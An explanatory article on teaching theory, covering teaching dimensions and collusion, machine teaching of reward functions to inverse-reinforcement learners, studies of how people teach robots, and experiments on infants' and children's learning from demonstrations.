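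The learner can need fewer examples in the same way, without the recursion, if it and the teacher share an order of preference among the concepts. In preference-based teaching, the learner picks its favourite among the concepts that fit the examples. A concept's teaching set then doesn't have to rule out concepts the learner likes less (*RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs*, 2025). Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, require the preferences to form a partial order, which prevents cycles. If a learner preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would have no favourite when all three fitted.

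A learner that prefers the concept "nothing" to every other concept on the island needs no examples to learn it. With cut-offs, a learner that always picks the highest cut-off that fits needs only one example, the lowest positive number. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2019) notes that, for finite classes, the best choice of preferences gives the recursive teaching dimension.

This makes it harder to say what counts as assuming a teacher. A learner might pick the highest cut-off, or the rule that fixes the most switches, because it generally prefers specific rules. Zilles and colleagues point out that Leslie Valiant's standard 1984 learning algorithm, which was designed for random examples, does this for the switch rules. They reply that this preference does not work for every class. If every label is reversed, the helpful guess becomes the least specific rule that fits,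 and if only some items have their labels reversed, it is neither the most nor the least specific. The recursion can handle all of these cases because it works out a suitable order from the class itself.

### Honest teaching or a secret code?

Once a learner can draw conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples, the two could cheat by numbering the concepts and the mushrooms in advance and agreeing that mentioning mushroom i, whatever its label, means concept i. The true statement that kind 12 is harmless could then mean that kind 37 is poisonous. Theorists call this collusion or a coding trick, and it would make every class teachable with one example as long as there were at least as many items as concepts. Goldman and Kearns excluded it by requiring the examples to work for any learner that drops concepts the examples contradict, but this also excludes legitimate inferences from what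 a helpful teacher leaves out.

Zilles and colleagues describe a looser test that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996. The teacher's examples must be true of the concept, and the learner must still reach the same answer if someone adds more true examples. The mushroom code fails this test because if kind 12 stands for "only 37" and kind 13 for "only 38", a learner told that both 12 and 13 are harmless cannot know which message to believe. Recursive teaching passes, because hearing about more harmless kinds doesn't change the learner's conclusion that nothing is poisonous.

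Passing the test does not guarantee that teaching looks honest. Suppose that a visitor needs to know whether a park allows dogs and whether it allows bicycles. There are four possibilities, and both the ordinary and the recursive teaching dimension are 2, one example for each fact. But the teacher and the visitor could agree on this scheme:

| What the park allows | The one fact that the teacher gives |
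|---|---|
| Dogs and bicycles | Dogs are allowed |
| Dogs only | Bicycles are forbidden |
| Neither | Dogs are forbidden |
| Bicycles only | Bicycles are allowed |

Each statement is true, and if someone adds the other fact, the visitor knows both. The scheme therefore passes Goldman and Mathias's test, although a visitor who hears only that dogs are allowed also concludes that bicycles are. This is non-clashing teaching, in which no two concepts each fit the other's teaching set. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced this model. Among models that pass the test and have the teacher give all the examples at once, it needs the fewest examples.

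The scheme still looks like a code. Swapping the roles of dogs and bicycles gives another scheme that works equally well, so the teacher and visitor must agree beforehand on which to use. Zilles and colleagues propose a different definition of collusion to rule out such agreements. Under it, renumbering the items or concepts, or reversing an item's labels, must not change how the method works. Subset teaching meets this condition but can fail Goldman and Mathias's test, so neither definition is a stricter version of the other.

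Simon and Telle (2026), in *Matching-based Parameters in Machine Teaching*, report that some recent papers describe Goldman and Mathias's test as unnatural for certain applications. One alternative requires that no concept's teaching set be contained in another's. This would rule out teaching the concept "nothing" by giving no examples, since the empty set is contained in every set. The restriction is sensible in practice, because a learner who has seen no examples cannot tell whether the teacher means "nothing" or has not started.

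### Comparing the teacher with chance

The usual measure of how hard a class is to learn from random examples is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of items that the concepts in the class can label in every possible combination. It determines roughly how many random examples a learner needs to get most labels right. The VC dimension is 1 for the mushrooms, because no two kinds can both be poisonous. It is also 1 for the cut-offs, because a lower number can't be positive while a higher one is negative. The teaching dimension is 100 for the mushrooms and 2 for the cut-offs, but the recursive teaching dimension is 1 for both.

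The match fails for Warmuth's class, cited by Simon and Telle, which has ten concepts on five items, a VC dimension of 2 and a recursive teaching dimension of 3. Nobody knows whether the recursive teaching dimension can grow faster than in proportion to the VC dimension, and the best proven upper bound grows with the square of the VC dimension. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (2025) addresses the closely related open problem of whether every class of VC dimension d contains at least one concept with a teaching set of size proportional to d. If so, the recursive teaching dimension would also grow at most in proportion to the VC dimension, because one could remove that concept and repeat the argument on the rest.

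The conjecture for non-clashing teaching is that a teacher never needs more examples than the VC dimension, d. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026) claims to prove this for all finite classes, but the proof fails. Its procedure repeatedly looks for d examples that fit only one remaining concept, assigns them to that concept and removes it. This is a form of recursive teaching, so the proof would also imply that the recursive teaching dimension never exceeds d, and Warmuth's class is a counterexample to that. In that class d is 2, and any labels for any two items fit at least two of the ten concepts, so the procedure cannot find a first concept to remove.

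Khazaliya and Kuske still described the conjecture as open in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (October 2026). They proved it for networks that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, where each concept consists of a point and its direct neighbours. Two examples are always enough for these concepts, down from the previous upper limit of five. Simon and Telle describe a version of subset teaching that never needs more examples than the VC dimension in any class, but it meets the newer conditions on collusion instead of Goldman and Mathias's test. The comparison between teaching and learning from random examples therefore depends partly on how theorists define collusion.

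### Machine teaching

Even when a small teaching set exists, it may be very hard to find. Goldman and Kearns showed that finding the smallest one is equivalent to the set-cover problem. Each example covers the wrong concepts it rules out, and the teacher must cover them all with as few examples as possible. No known method solves this efficiently in every case. Khazaliya and Kuske found that the problem is still hard for their networks, where even deciding whether one example is enough is NP-complete.

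Zhu and colleagues place these questions in a wider field, machine teaching, which studies how to choose training data that will produce a desired result in a learner. (The name has another use: Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Teaching*, apply it to making it easier for people without expertise in machine learning to build learning systems.) In the formulation of Zhu and colleagues, the teacher chooses a dataset D to minimise

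TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η × TeachingCost(D), where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D)

Here θ̂ is what the learner ends up with, the risk measures how far θ̂ is from the teacher's target, and η sets how much weight the teacher gives to the cost of the lesson. The teaching dimension is the special case in which the cost is the number of examples and the teacher requires exact learning. In other versions, the examples can be whole demonstrations, including ones meant to convey a reward function.

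The best dataset depends on the learner's algorithm, and it can contain false examples. Suppose the teacher wants to convey the line y = 2x with one point, at x = 1. A learner that uses ordinary least squares will find the line from the true value, y = 2. Ridge regression pulls estimates towards zero, and with a penalty of 1 it would infer a slope of only 1. To get the right slope, the teacher has to show this learner the false value y = 4. The same mathematics describes data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to change what a model learns, for example so that a spam filter lets certain messages through.

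In most machine teaching, the student does not assume it has a teacher, and usually treats the data as a random sample. Recursive and preference-based teaching are exceptions. Zhu and colleagues also describe learners that help people to teach them. A program that learns cut-offs can explain how to teach one without being told which cut-off the person has in mind. For example, it can explain that to teach a cut-off of 0.3, the person should show a negative example at 0.29 and a positive one at 0.31.

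## Which demonstrations best teach a reward function, and do people give them?

A teacher can convey a cut-off by giving the learner correctly labelled numbers, but a demonstration of a task has no labels, and many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, if every outcome is worth zero, all routes are equally good, so no route can rule out that reward function. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes two common ways to choose among the reward functions that fit. Maximum-margin methods look for one that separates the demonstrated behaviour from worse behaviour, and maximum-entropy methods select the one that requires the fewest assumptions beyond the demonstrations. A teacher can also help by choosing demonstrations that fit fewer reward functions.

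### What one choice rules out

Research on this problem usually assumes that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of features, such as the colour of a tile:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

The learner knows the map and the features φ but not the weights w. If the demonstrator takes action a in state s when action b was available, a learner that expects no mistakes can conclude that a was at least as good as b. Let μ(s, a) be the total of each feature that the demonstrator would collect by taking a and then acting as well as possible, with later steps counting for slightly less. The learner's conclusion is then:

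w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

With two features, each pair of weights is a point on a plane, and the inequality keeps only the points on one side of a line through the origin. With more features, the line becomes a flat surface, and the points kept on one side of it form a half-space. Every rejected action adds a half-space, and only weights that lie in all of them remain candidates.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with six tiles:

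| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | White (end) | Grey | White |
| **Bottom** | White | White | White |

Someone starting at the top right can go straight through the grey tile or take the long way round, along the bottom row. Each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Suppose the demonstrator goes round. Leaving out the starting tile, which both routes share, this shows that:

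w_white × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) ≥ w_grey + 0.9 × w_white

This simplifies to w_grey ≤ 2.539 × w_white. The demonstrator also goes to the end without delay, which shows that white tiles have no positive value (w_white ≤ 0). If a white tile loses the demonstrator 1 point, a grey one must lose at least 2.539.

These two inequalities define the behavioural equivalence class of the demonstrator's policy (its rule for what to do in every state). This class is the set of all weights that make the policy optimal. The learner still cannot tell whether a grey tile deducts 3 points or 10, but the best routes on this board are the same either way.

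If the same demonstrator starts at the bottom right instead, the learner finds out much less, even though the demonstrator follows the same policy without mistakes. The route along the bottom row is no longer than the route through the grey tile, so choosing it shows only that grey is no better than white. The penalty for a grey tile might be 1.5 points, in which case the best route from the top right would go straight through it, so the learner still doesn't know which route to take from there.

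### Choosing where to start

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) presents an algorithm that chooses informative demonstrations. It draws many sets of reward weights at random and measures the learner's uncertainty as the share that satisfies the half-space constraints from the demonstrations chosen so far. For each possible starting point, it calculates how many more sets the optimal route from there would eliminate. It adds to the lesson the route that would eliminate the most, and repeats until little uncertainty remains.

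Picking the best next demonstration each time does not always produce the best lesson overall, but it cannot do very badly. A demonstration never eliminates more weights late in a lesson than it would have earlier, and a standard theorem then guarantees that the algorithm eliminates at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best lesson of the same length would. (Cakmak and Lopes's printed version applies this factor to the share that survives, which would make the algorithm's lesson better than the best possible one.)

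Cakmak and Lopes tested the algorithm on four navigation tasks. The demonstrations it chose tended to start where the demonstrator had a close decision to make. In one task, where crossing dark terrain was penalized, a single demonstration was enough. It started where the long way round was only just worth taking, so the learner could infer roughly how large the penalty was. Learners needed about 16 times as many demonstrations from random starting points to do equally well in the two tasks with one goal, and about 8 times as many in the two tasks with two goals. The random demonstrations also followed the optimal policy, so the difference came from which optimal routes were shown.

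Brown and Niekum found two problems with measuring uncertainty by volume. A small volume of surviving weights can still include some that lead to bad behaviour. The more serious problem arises when two actions are equally good and the lesson shows both, because the learner then concludes that their values are exactly equal. The surviving weights lie on a flat surface, which has no volume, so the algorithm ends the lesson even if it has taught the learner nothing about some of the other features.

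Their own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), starts from the half-spaces that the learner needs:

1. Compute the optimal policy and the feature totals for every action in every state.
2. Write down the half-space for each comparison between an optimal action and an alternative.
3. Delete every half-space that the others already imply. On the six-tile board, this leaves two.
4. Generate optimal routes from every starting point and note which of the remaining half-spaces each route establishes.
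5. Add the route that establishes the most missing half-spaces, and repeat until none is missing.

The route from the top right of the six-tile board establishes both half-spaces, so one demonstration is enough. Brown and Niekum then compared the two methods on 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features, using single actions as demonstrations:

| Method | Actions shown | Average loss of reward | Wrong actions by the learner | Computing time |
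|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31% | 568 seconds |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 19% | 10,291 seconds |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 second |

The volume method gave shorter lessons, but they left out things that the learner needed to know.

### What the guarantee covers

For algorithms like SCOT, the standard guarantee is that a lesson establishing every half-space is longer than the shortest such lesson by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of half-spaces. With 20 half-spaces, the lesson could be up to about 3.6 times as long as the shortest one. Brown and Niekum state that SCOT comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the minimum number of demonstrations, but that factor applies to how many half-spaces a fixed number of demonstrations can establish. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) gives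 a logarithmic guarantee for a learner that copies actions instead of inferring rewards, and proves that finding the shortest lesson for that learner is NP-hard.

SCOT's guarantee assumes that the demonstrations contain no errors and that the learner treats them as error-free. It also doesn't account for weights at the edge of the equivalence class. On the six-tile board, rewards of 0 for white and −1 for grey satisfy both inequalities, but a learner with those weights can wander around the white tiles forever without penalty. This is a counterexample to Brown and Niekum's claim that any weights in the class lead to equally good behaviour unless they give every state the same reward.

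A lesson that is sufficient for one board may also fail on another. Suppose the learner loses 1 point for crossing a white tile, and on a new board it must cross five white tiles to avoid a grey one. If it loses 3 points for crossing grey, the best route goes through the grey tile, but if it loses 10, the best route goes around. The learner cannot tell from the six-tile lesson which route is better. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) addresses this by extending the set-cover method. The teacher first selects environments that reveal different constraints on the reward, then selects feedback within each one. This extension is important because inferring a reward function is most useful when the learner has to act somewhere new.

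### A learner that sees fewer features

SCOT assumes that the teacher and the learner describe the world with the same features. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies what happens when they don't. For example, a human driver might notice that a pedestrian is about to cross, while the car has only distance sensors.

In their simplest example, five tiles in a row are worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the agent has to keep moving. The learner can tell only whether it is on the middle tile, and it tries to visit that tile as often as the teacher did. The optimal policy is to go right and then alternate between the last two tiles, which earns an average of 0.75 per step in the long run. But a learner that goes left and alternates between the first two tiles visits the middle tile just as often and loses 0.75 per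 step. A teacher who wants to limit the damage from such a misunderstanding does better to alternate between the middle tile and the one to its right. This earns the teacher only 0.25 per step, but the worst policy that visits the middle tile equally often loses only 0.25.

Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity called teaching risk. After scaling the true weights to length 1, it is the length of the part that the learner cannot perceive. If the learner matches the teacher perfectly on the features it can see, then:

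difference in reward ≤ teaching risk × distance between their full feature totals

In the five-tile example, the teaching risk is 1, the highest possible value, because the only tile the learner can recognise is worth nothing. The risk falls to 0.77 if the learner can also recognise the rightmost tile, and to 0.45 if it can recognise the leftmost tile as well.

The proposed method therefore teaches features as well as behaviour. Teaching a feature could mean pointing out something a person had ignored or installing a sensor on a robot. At each step, the teacher adds the available feature that lowers the risk most. Across 100 random gridworlds, this worked better than adding features at random, and almost as well as simulating the learner with every possible feature. The bound was pessimistic, as learners often did well even when the risk was fairly high.

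A mismatch can also make a good teacher look incompetent. Haug and colleagues prove that whenever the risk is above zero, the teacher's optimal policy looks suboptimal under every reward function the learner can express, so a literal learner can explain the teacher's behaviour only as error. Their proof assumes that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. In a finite gridworld the set has corners, so a small mismatch may go unnoticed.

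In one condition of the user study in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot explained which part of the task it did not understand, and participants then had to give a demonstration that focused on only that part. This leaves the teacher with less to guess, but the robot must be able to identify the gaps in its own understanding.

### Adapting to the learner's progress

SCOT chooses all its demonstrations in advance, but a teacher can also choose each one after watching the learner, as a driving instructor does. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze et al., 2019) models this kind of teaching with a learner that adjusts its weights slightly after each demonstration.

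The "omniscient" teacher knows the learner's current weights and exactly how it updates them. It always shows the demonstration that will bring the weights closest to the target. To bring the learner's reward within ε of the teacher's, it needs a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε), so each tenfold improvement in accuracy takes about the same number of extra demonstrations. This assumes that suitable demonstrations exist and that the learner can represent a good enough reward function.

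A real teacher cannot see the learner's weights, so Kamalaruban and colleagues also designed a "black-box" teacher that tests the learner from time to time and then demonstrates the task on which the learner's reward differs most from the teacher's. They compared both teachers with random demonstrations in a simple driving simulator. The learner could already avoid cars and stones but had to learn about grass, pedestrians and lanes reserved for shared cars. Averaged over ten runs, it improved much faster with either teacher. On the reserved lanes, the black-box teacher did better than the omniscient one because it concentrated on the tasks where the learner was losing the most reward.

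That strategy failed when Kamalaruban and colleagues changed the reward so that driving in the reserved lane was good unless police were present. The learner could only add up weighted features, so it could not represent this exception. The black-box teacher kept demonstrating that task even though the learner was making no progress on it, so the learner did worse overall than with random demonstrations. The problem disappeared when the researchers gave the learner a more flexible reward function. A teacher therefore needs to recognise when a student cannot learn something, no matter how often the teacher demonstrates it.

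Later methods need less knowledge about the learner. *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (2021) proposes an interactive method that doesn't need to know how the learner updates. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023), the teacher chooses situations to test the learner in and infers the learner's current reward function from its actions. The 2023 paper also notes that SCOT did no better than random demonstrations in earlier experiments in its test environment. One plausible reason is that SCOT plans for a learner that treats each action as a strict constraint, while the learners in those experiments change their weights gradually and may need repetition.

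### How close people come to the optimum

Cakmak and Lopes measured how close people come to the best possible lesson when they mean to teach, which the experiments by Ho and colleagues did not show. They had 80 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk teach an imaginary robot to cross the terrain of another planet. Participants chose only the starting points, and the software drew the optimal route from each one. Each person taught one of four tasks, and the best teacher won a $4 prize.

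The researchers told half of the participants only to choose the most informative paths. The other half also read a short explanation of what makes a path informative. It said that a good path shows all types of terrain and starts where the alternatives are also good options. Each group contained ten people:

| Task | Optimal lessons without guidance | Optimal lessons with guidance | Possible weights left without guidance | Possible weights left with guidance | Possible weights left by the optimal lesson |
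|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Both terrains cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| 2: Dark terrain costs ten times more | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% |
| 3: Two equal goals | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% |
| 4: One goal worth twice the other | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% |

Without guidance, only 5 of the 40 people gave an optimal lesson. Some of them clearly understood the principle, such as one who tried "to involve as many crossroads as possible". With guidance, 17 of 40 gave an optimal lesson, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the guided lessons still left far more possible reward weights than the optimal ones did, especially in Task 2. Common mistakes included assuming that the longest path was the most informative, starting very close to the goal, and giving too few demonstrations. Guidance significantly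 reduced the number of remaining weights only in Task 2. (Cakmak and Lopes write Task 3, but they report p = .07 for that task.) With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed real differences in the other tasks.

People also depart from the optimum when they teach something much simpler than a reward function. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person could pick up with one hand. Participants first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler from least to most graspable and labelled each one. They then taught the robot by holding up as few photographs as they thought necessary and saying whether each object was graspable. Unknown to the participants, the robot learned nothing and only followed movement with its gaze.

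This is essentially the problem of teaching a cut-off, so two objects, one on either side of the boundary, would have been enough. People used about eight on average, and nobody started near the boundary. Twenty people started with the most graspable object, six with the least graspable, and five with something else. Fourteen began with contrasting examples and usually worked inwards, another 14 mostly moved along the scale in one direction, and three showed only graspable objects.

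Khan and colleagues argue that starting with clear cases can be rational. The participants may have thought that the robot would notice the objects' colour, weight and many other irrelevant features. Two objects near the boundary are almost equally graspable but may differ greatly in colour, so a robot could easily conclude that colour is what matters. A toothbrush and a building differ much more in graspability.

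Their model makes this precise. The learner picks at random among all the cut-offs, on any feature, that fit the two examples. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, and the true cut-off is halfway along the relevant one. If g is the distance between the two examples on the relevant feature, centred on the cut-off, and c is the total distance between them on all the irrelevant features, the learner's expected error is:

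error = (g²/2 + c) / (2(g + c))

With no irrelevant features, c is 0 and the error is g/4, so the examples should be as close to the boundary as possible. With ten irrelevant features, c averages about 3.3. Two examples right at the boundary then give an error of about 50%, no better than guessing, while two at the extremes give about 44%. This gain is modest, but starting at the boundary is now the worst choice. Whether these people were bad teachers therefore depends on which learner they had in mind. The model explains why they started with clear cases, but not why so many of them then moved along the scale in one direction.

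### Training people to teach

Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, proposed using teaching algorithms to improve human teaching more generally. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, later tested feedback for people teaching robots, in experiments with 30 and 36 participants. Teachers found it difficult to give effective demonstrations, but feedback improved their teaching efficiency by about 169–180% compared with unguided teaching.

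Feedback can also be specific to each movement. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024), a screen shows novices one arrow for the action they gave and another for the correct action after each demonstration. The system must already know the correct action, in which case the robot doesn't need a teacher for that skill, so the training is useful only if people can apply what they learned to other skills. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) tested this in *Training People to Reward Robots* by having novices practise teaching one motor skill with only eight demonstrations. Guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on that skill and by 70% on skills the novices had not seen during training. This suggests that people learned something general about teaching, although an improvement over unguided novices doesn't show how close they came to the optimum.

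Even people who know what to show may have trouble showing it. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected demonstrations from 40 non-experts who operated a robot in a public space to add toppings to ice cream. The demonstrations were suboptimal, partly because people made control errors and partly because they were exploring. SCOT's guarantee assumes optimal demonstrations, and the software in Cakmak and Lopes's study ensured them by drawing the routes. That study's figure of 5 in 40 people teaching optimally may therefore overstate how often untrained people would do so with a real robot.

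### Expecting the best demonstration

Brown and Niekum also built a learner that expects a near-optimal lesson. For each possible reward function, it compares how much the demonstrations reveal with how much a SCOT lesson of the same length would have revealed. The larger the gap, the less probability it assigns to that reward function. A parameter, λ, controls how strongly the gap affects these probabilities, and at λ = 0 the learner is a literal one. In a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random reward functions, it needed fewer demonstrations than the literal learner. But SCOT had generated those demonstrations, so the learner's assumption about its teacher was correct.

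Suppose a learner on the six-tile board knows that the penalty for a white tile is 1 point and thinks the penalty for a grey tile is equally likely to be 1.5 or 10. If it is 10, an optimal teacher gives one demonstration, starting at the top right. If it is 1.5, the teacher needs two demonstrations, one from the top right and one from the bottom right, in either order. Now suppose the penalty is actually 10, but an untrained human teacher starts at the bottom right and walks along the bottom row.

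A literal learner remains undecided, because that route is optimal in both cases. A learner that expects optimal teaching becomes certain that grey costs only 1.5, since a teacher who wanted to convey a cost of 10 would have started at the top right. When this learner starts at the top right, it will walk straight through the grey tile. The demonstrator followed an optimal route but chose an uninformative place to start, as most untrained teachers did in Cakmak and Lopes's study.

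The conclusion is less extreme if the learner allows for imperfect teachers. Suppose it expects a teacher conveying a cost of 10 to start at the top right three times out of four and at the bottom right otherwise. After seeing the demonstration, its belief that grey costs 10 falls from 1/2 to (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3. The learner still considers the wrong cost more likely, but another demonstration can change that.

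Allowing for random lapses is not enough if people follow a different strategy from the one the learner expects. A learner that expected Khan and colleagues' participants to start at the boundary would see the most graspable object first and conclude that almost nothing else was graspable. The learner needs a model of how people usually teach, including their habit of starting with clear cases.

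## How do children learn from someone who addresses them?

Young children cannot know how good their teachers are, but they often get a clear sign that someone is teaching them. An adult who wants to show a baby something usually catches its eye, calls its name or switches to a sing-song voice. Psychologists call these signals ostensive cues, because they show the baby that the message is meant for it.

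In 2009, Gergely Csibra and György Gergely set out a theory based on such cues, called natural pedagogy. According to the theory, infants notice ostensive cues and then expect the adult to refer to something, so they look for the object of the adult's gaze or gesture. They also expect to learn something that will hold on other occasions, such as what this kind of object is for, rather than just what the adult wants at that moment. Such an infant would interpret an adult's actions pedagogically when the adult addresses it and literally otherwise.

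*Meaning as mentalization* lists three cues that infants may already recognise at 4 to 5 months: eye contact, infant-directed speech, and an adult responding in turn to what the baby does. The evidence that infants then expect the adult to refer to something comes mostly from studies of gaze. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* describes the first of these studies. In it, 6.5-month-olds followed an adult's gaze after eye contact or infant-directed speech, but not after an animation over the adult's face caught their attention.

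### Lighting a lamp with the forehead

The best-known experiments on what infants learn from a demonstration began in 1988, when Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who lit up a box by leaning forward and pressing it with his forehead. Almost 70% of them later did the same, according to *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*. Infants who had not seen the demonstration never pressed the box with their heads. The copying is puzzling because it is easier to press the box by hand.

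Gergely, Bekkering and Király, in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, proposed that infants copy an odd action only if it seems the most sensible one open to the adult. In their version of the head-touch experiment, the adult had a blanket round her shoulders. When her hands lay free on the table, 69% of the infants copied the head touch, compared with 21% when she was holding the blanket closed with both hands. On this account, having her hands full explained why the adult used her head, but if they were free she must have had some other reason.

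Two of these researchers later rejected that explanation. Király, Csibra and Gergely, in *Beyond rational imitation* (2013), point out that all the infants in the earlier study also used their hands, usually first, so they already knew the easier method. They also object that the explanation counted both copying and not copying as rational, so no result could contradict it.

In the new explanation, an infant whom the adult addresses with ostensive cues expects to learn how to use the lamp. If the adult's hands are busy holding a blanket, that explains why she used her head, and the infant learns that touching the lamp lights it. If her hands are free, nothing explains the head touch, so the infant concludes that using the head is part of what she is teaching. Without ostensive cues, the infant has no reason to expect a lesson, so the explanation predicts that the infant will not learn to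 use the head.

To test this, Király and colleagues showed the head touch to 69 infants aged 14 months. In half of the groups the adult looked at the infant, called its name and made eye contact between demonstrations. In the other half she ignored the infant, who was playing nearby, and used a buzzer to get its attention. Ten minutes later, the researchers counted how many infants touched the lamp with their heads or leaned to within 10 cm of it:

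| | Adult's hands free | Adult's hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| **Adult addressed the infant** | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| **Adult ignored the infant** | 5 of 17 (29%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |

Free hands increased copying only when the adult had addressed the infant, and the interaction was significant (p = .012). The printed p value for the difference in the top row, .018, comes from a one-sided test, but the difference is still significant in a two-sided test (p = .037). The most direct test of the theory compares the two groups who saw free hands, 11 of 17 against 5 of 17. That difference is not significant on its own (two-sided Fisher p ≈ .08), so the evidence for the theory depends heavily on a few infants.

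The groups also differed in ways other than ostensive cues. Infants whom the adult ignored watched from about two metres instead of one, and she was not in the room when they tried the lamp. A second experiment tested whether her absence mattered. All 45 infants saw the free-handed, ostensive demonstration. A week later, 9 of 13 copied it with the adult present and 9 of 18 with only a parent there, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .46). In a third group, the adult stopped 2 cm short of the lamp and it did not light. Only 1 of 14 infants copied her, so ostensive cues do not make infants copy every action they see.

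### "Look, watch this"

According to natural pedagogy, children also generalise from what an adult shows them. Butler and Markman tested this in 2012 by keeping the event the same and varying the adult's manner. An experimenter told children that a wooden block was called a "blicket". Later, as he tidied a table, the block ended up on top of some paperclips, and they stuck to it. In the accidental version he seemed to drop the block and said "Oops!". In the intentional version he placed it there on purpose without engaging the child, and in the communicative version he first said "Look, watch this". The 3- and 4-year-olds then got paperclips and other blickets, but these blickets were not magnetic.

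Four-year-olds in the communicative group explored these blickets for longer and tried more often to pick up paperclips with them. The accidental and intentional groups did not detectably differ, so seeing someone act on purpose was apparently not enough to persuade four-year-olds that blickets in general are magnetic. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

*Preschoolers' use of communicative cues to guide inductive inference* (Butler, 2012) reports six experiments of this type with 312 children. A communicative demonstration strengthened their generalisations and led them to define a new kind of object by its function instead of its appearance. But *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences* (Butler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) notes that in some contexts young children take almost any confident, intentional action on an unfamiliar object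 as the proper way to use it. Being taught may therefore only make them rely more on a conclusion they would have drawn anyway.

### One squeak and three hidden functions

If children treat a demonstration as a complete lesson, they should also learn from what the teacher leaves out. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 85 children aged 4 to 6 in a science museum. The researchers built a toy from coloured pipes and gave it four functions that were not obvious. Pulling one tube out of another made a squeak, a hidden button turned on a light, a pad played notes, and a pair of tubes held mirrors that showed the child's face reversed.

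In the pedagogical condition, the experimenter said she would show the child how her toy worked, then made it squeak and repeated the action. In the interrupted condition, she did the same, then said she had to stop because she had forgotten to write something down. In the naive condition, she claimed to have just found the toy and made it squeak as if by accident. In the baseline condition, she only looked at the toy. She then told every child to see if they could figure out how the toy worked, and left them to play.

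| Condition | Time playing | Kinds of action tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical | 119 s | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 180 s | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Naive | 133 s | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Baseline | 206 s | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |

The children who had an uninterrupted lesson found about 40% fewer of the other functions than the other children did on average. They also tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute, so their shorter playing time does not explain the whole difference.

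Bonawitz and colleagues compared the pedagogical group with the average of the other three on each measure, and every difference was significant. This test doesn't require the other three groups to be alike, although they say it does. The interrupted group matters most, because it received the same ostensive cues and demonstration as the pedagogical group. The interrupted children found as many functions as the naive and baseline groups. But in the first minute they averaged 3.75 kinds of action, closer to the pedagogical group's 3.16 than to the naive group's 4.90. An interruption therefore seems to weaken the effect of a lesson without always removing it.

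A second experiment, with 64 preschoolers, tested whether the experimenter had to address the child. She demonstrated the squeak to the child directly, to another child two metres away, or to the child's own parent. In a fourth condition she made the toy squeak for her own pleasure, saying that she liked it. Children who watched another child's lesson found 0.75 of the other functions on average, similar to the 0.50 found by children who were taught directly. Those who watched their parent's lesson found 1.31, and those who saw the experimenter amuse herself found 1.00.

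Bonawitz and colleagues' explanation is that a lesson for another child should suit any child who knows about as little, but a lesson for an adult might leave out things that adults already know or don't care about. Bonawitz and colleagues cannot rule out that the children paid less attention to a familiar parent than to an unfamiliar child, although they learned about the squeak equally well in both cases.

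### What an omission is worth

If a teacher is informed and helpful, an omission is good evidence that there is nothing more to find, as with the mushrooms on the island. Suppose a child thinks a toy that squeaks is equally likely to light up or not, and that a helpful expert would show the light nine times out of ten if the toy had one. After seeing the expert demonstrate only the squeak, the child should lower its belief in the light from 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9%.

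If the adult found the squeak by accident, the demonstration is no evidence about whether there is a light, and the child should still put the chance of one at 50%. A child who thinks the adult is equally likely to be an expert or a novice should put it at 0.55 / (0.55 + 1), or about 35%. A child who mistakes a novice for an expert stops looking for a light that has a 50% chance of being there.

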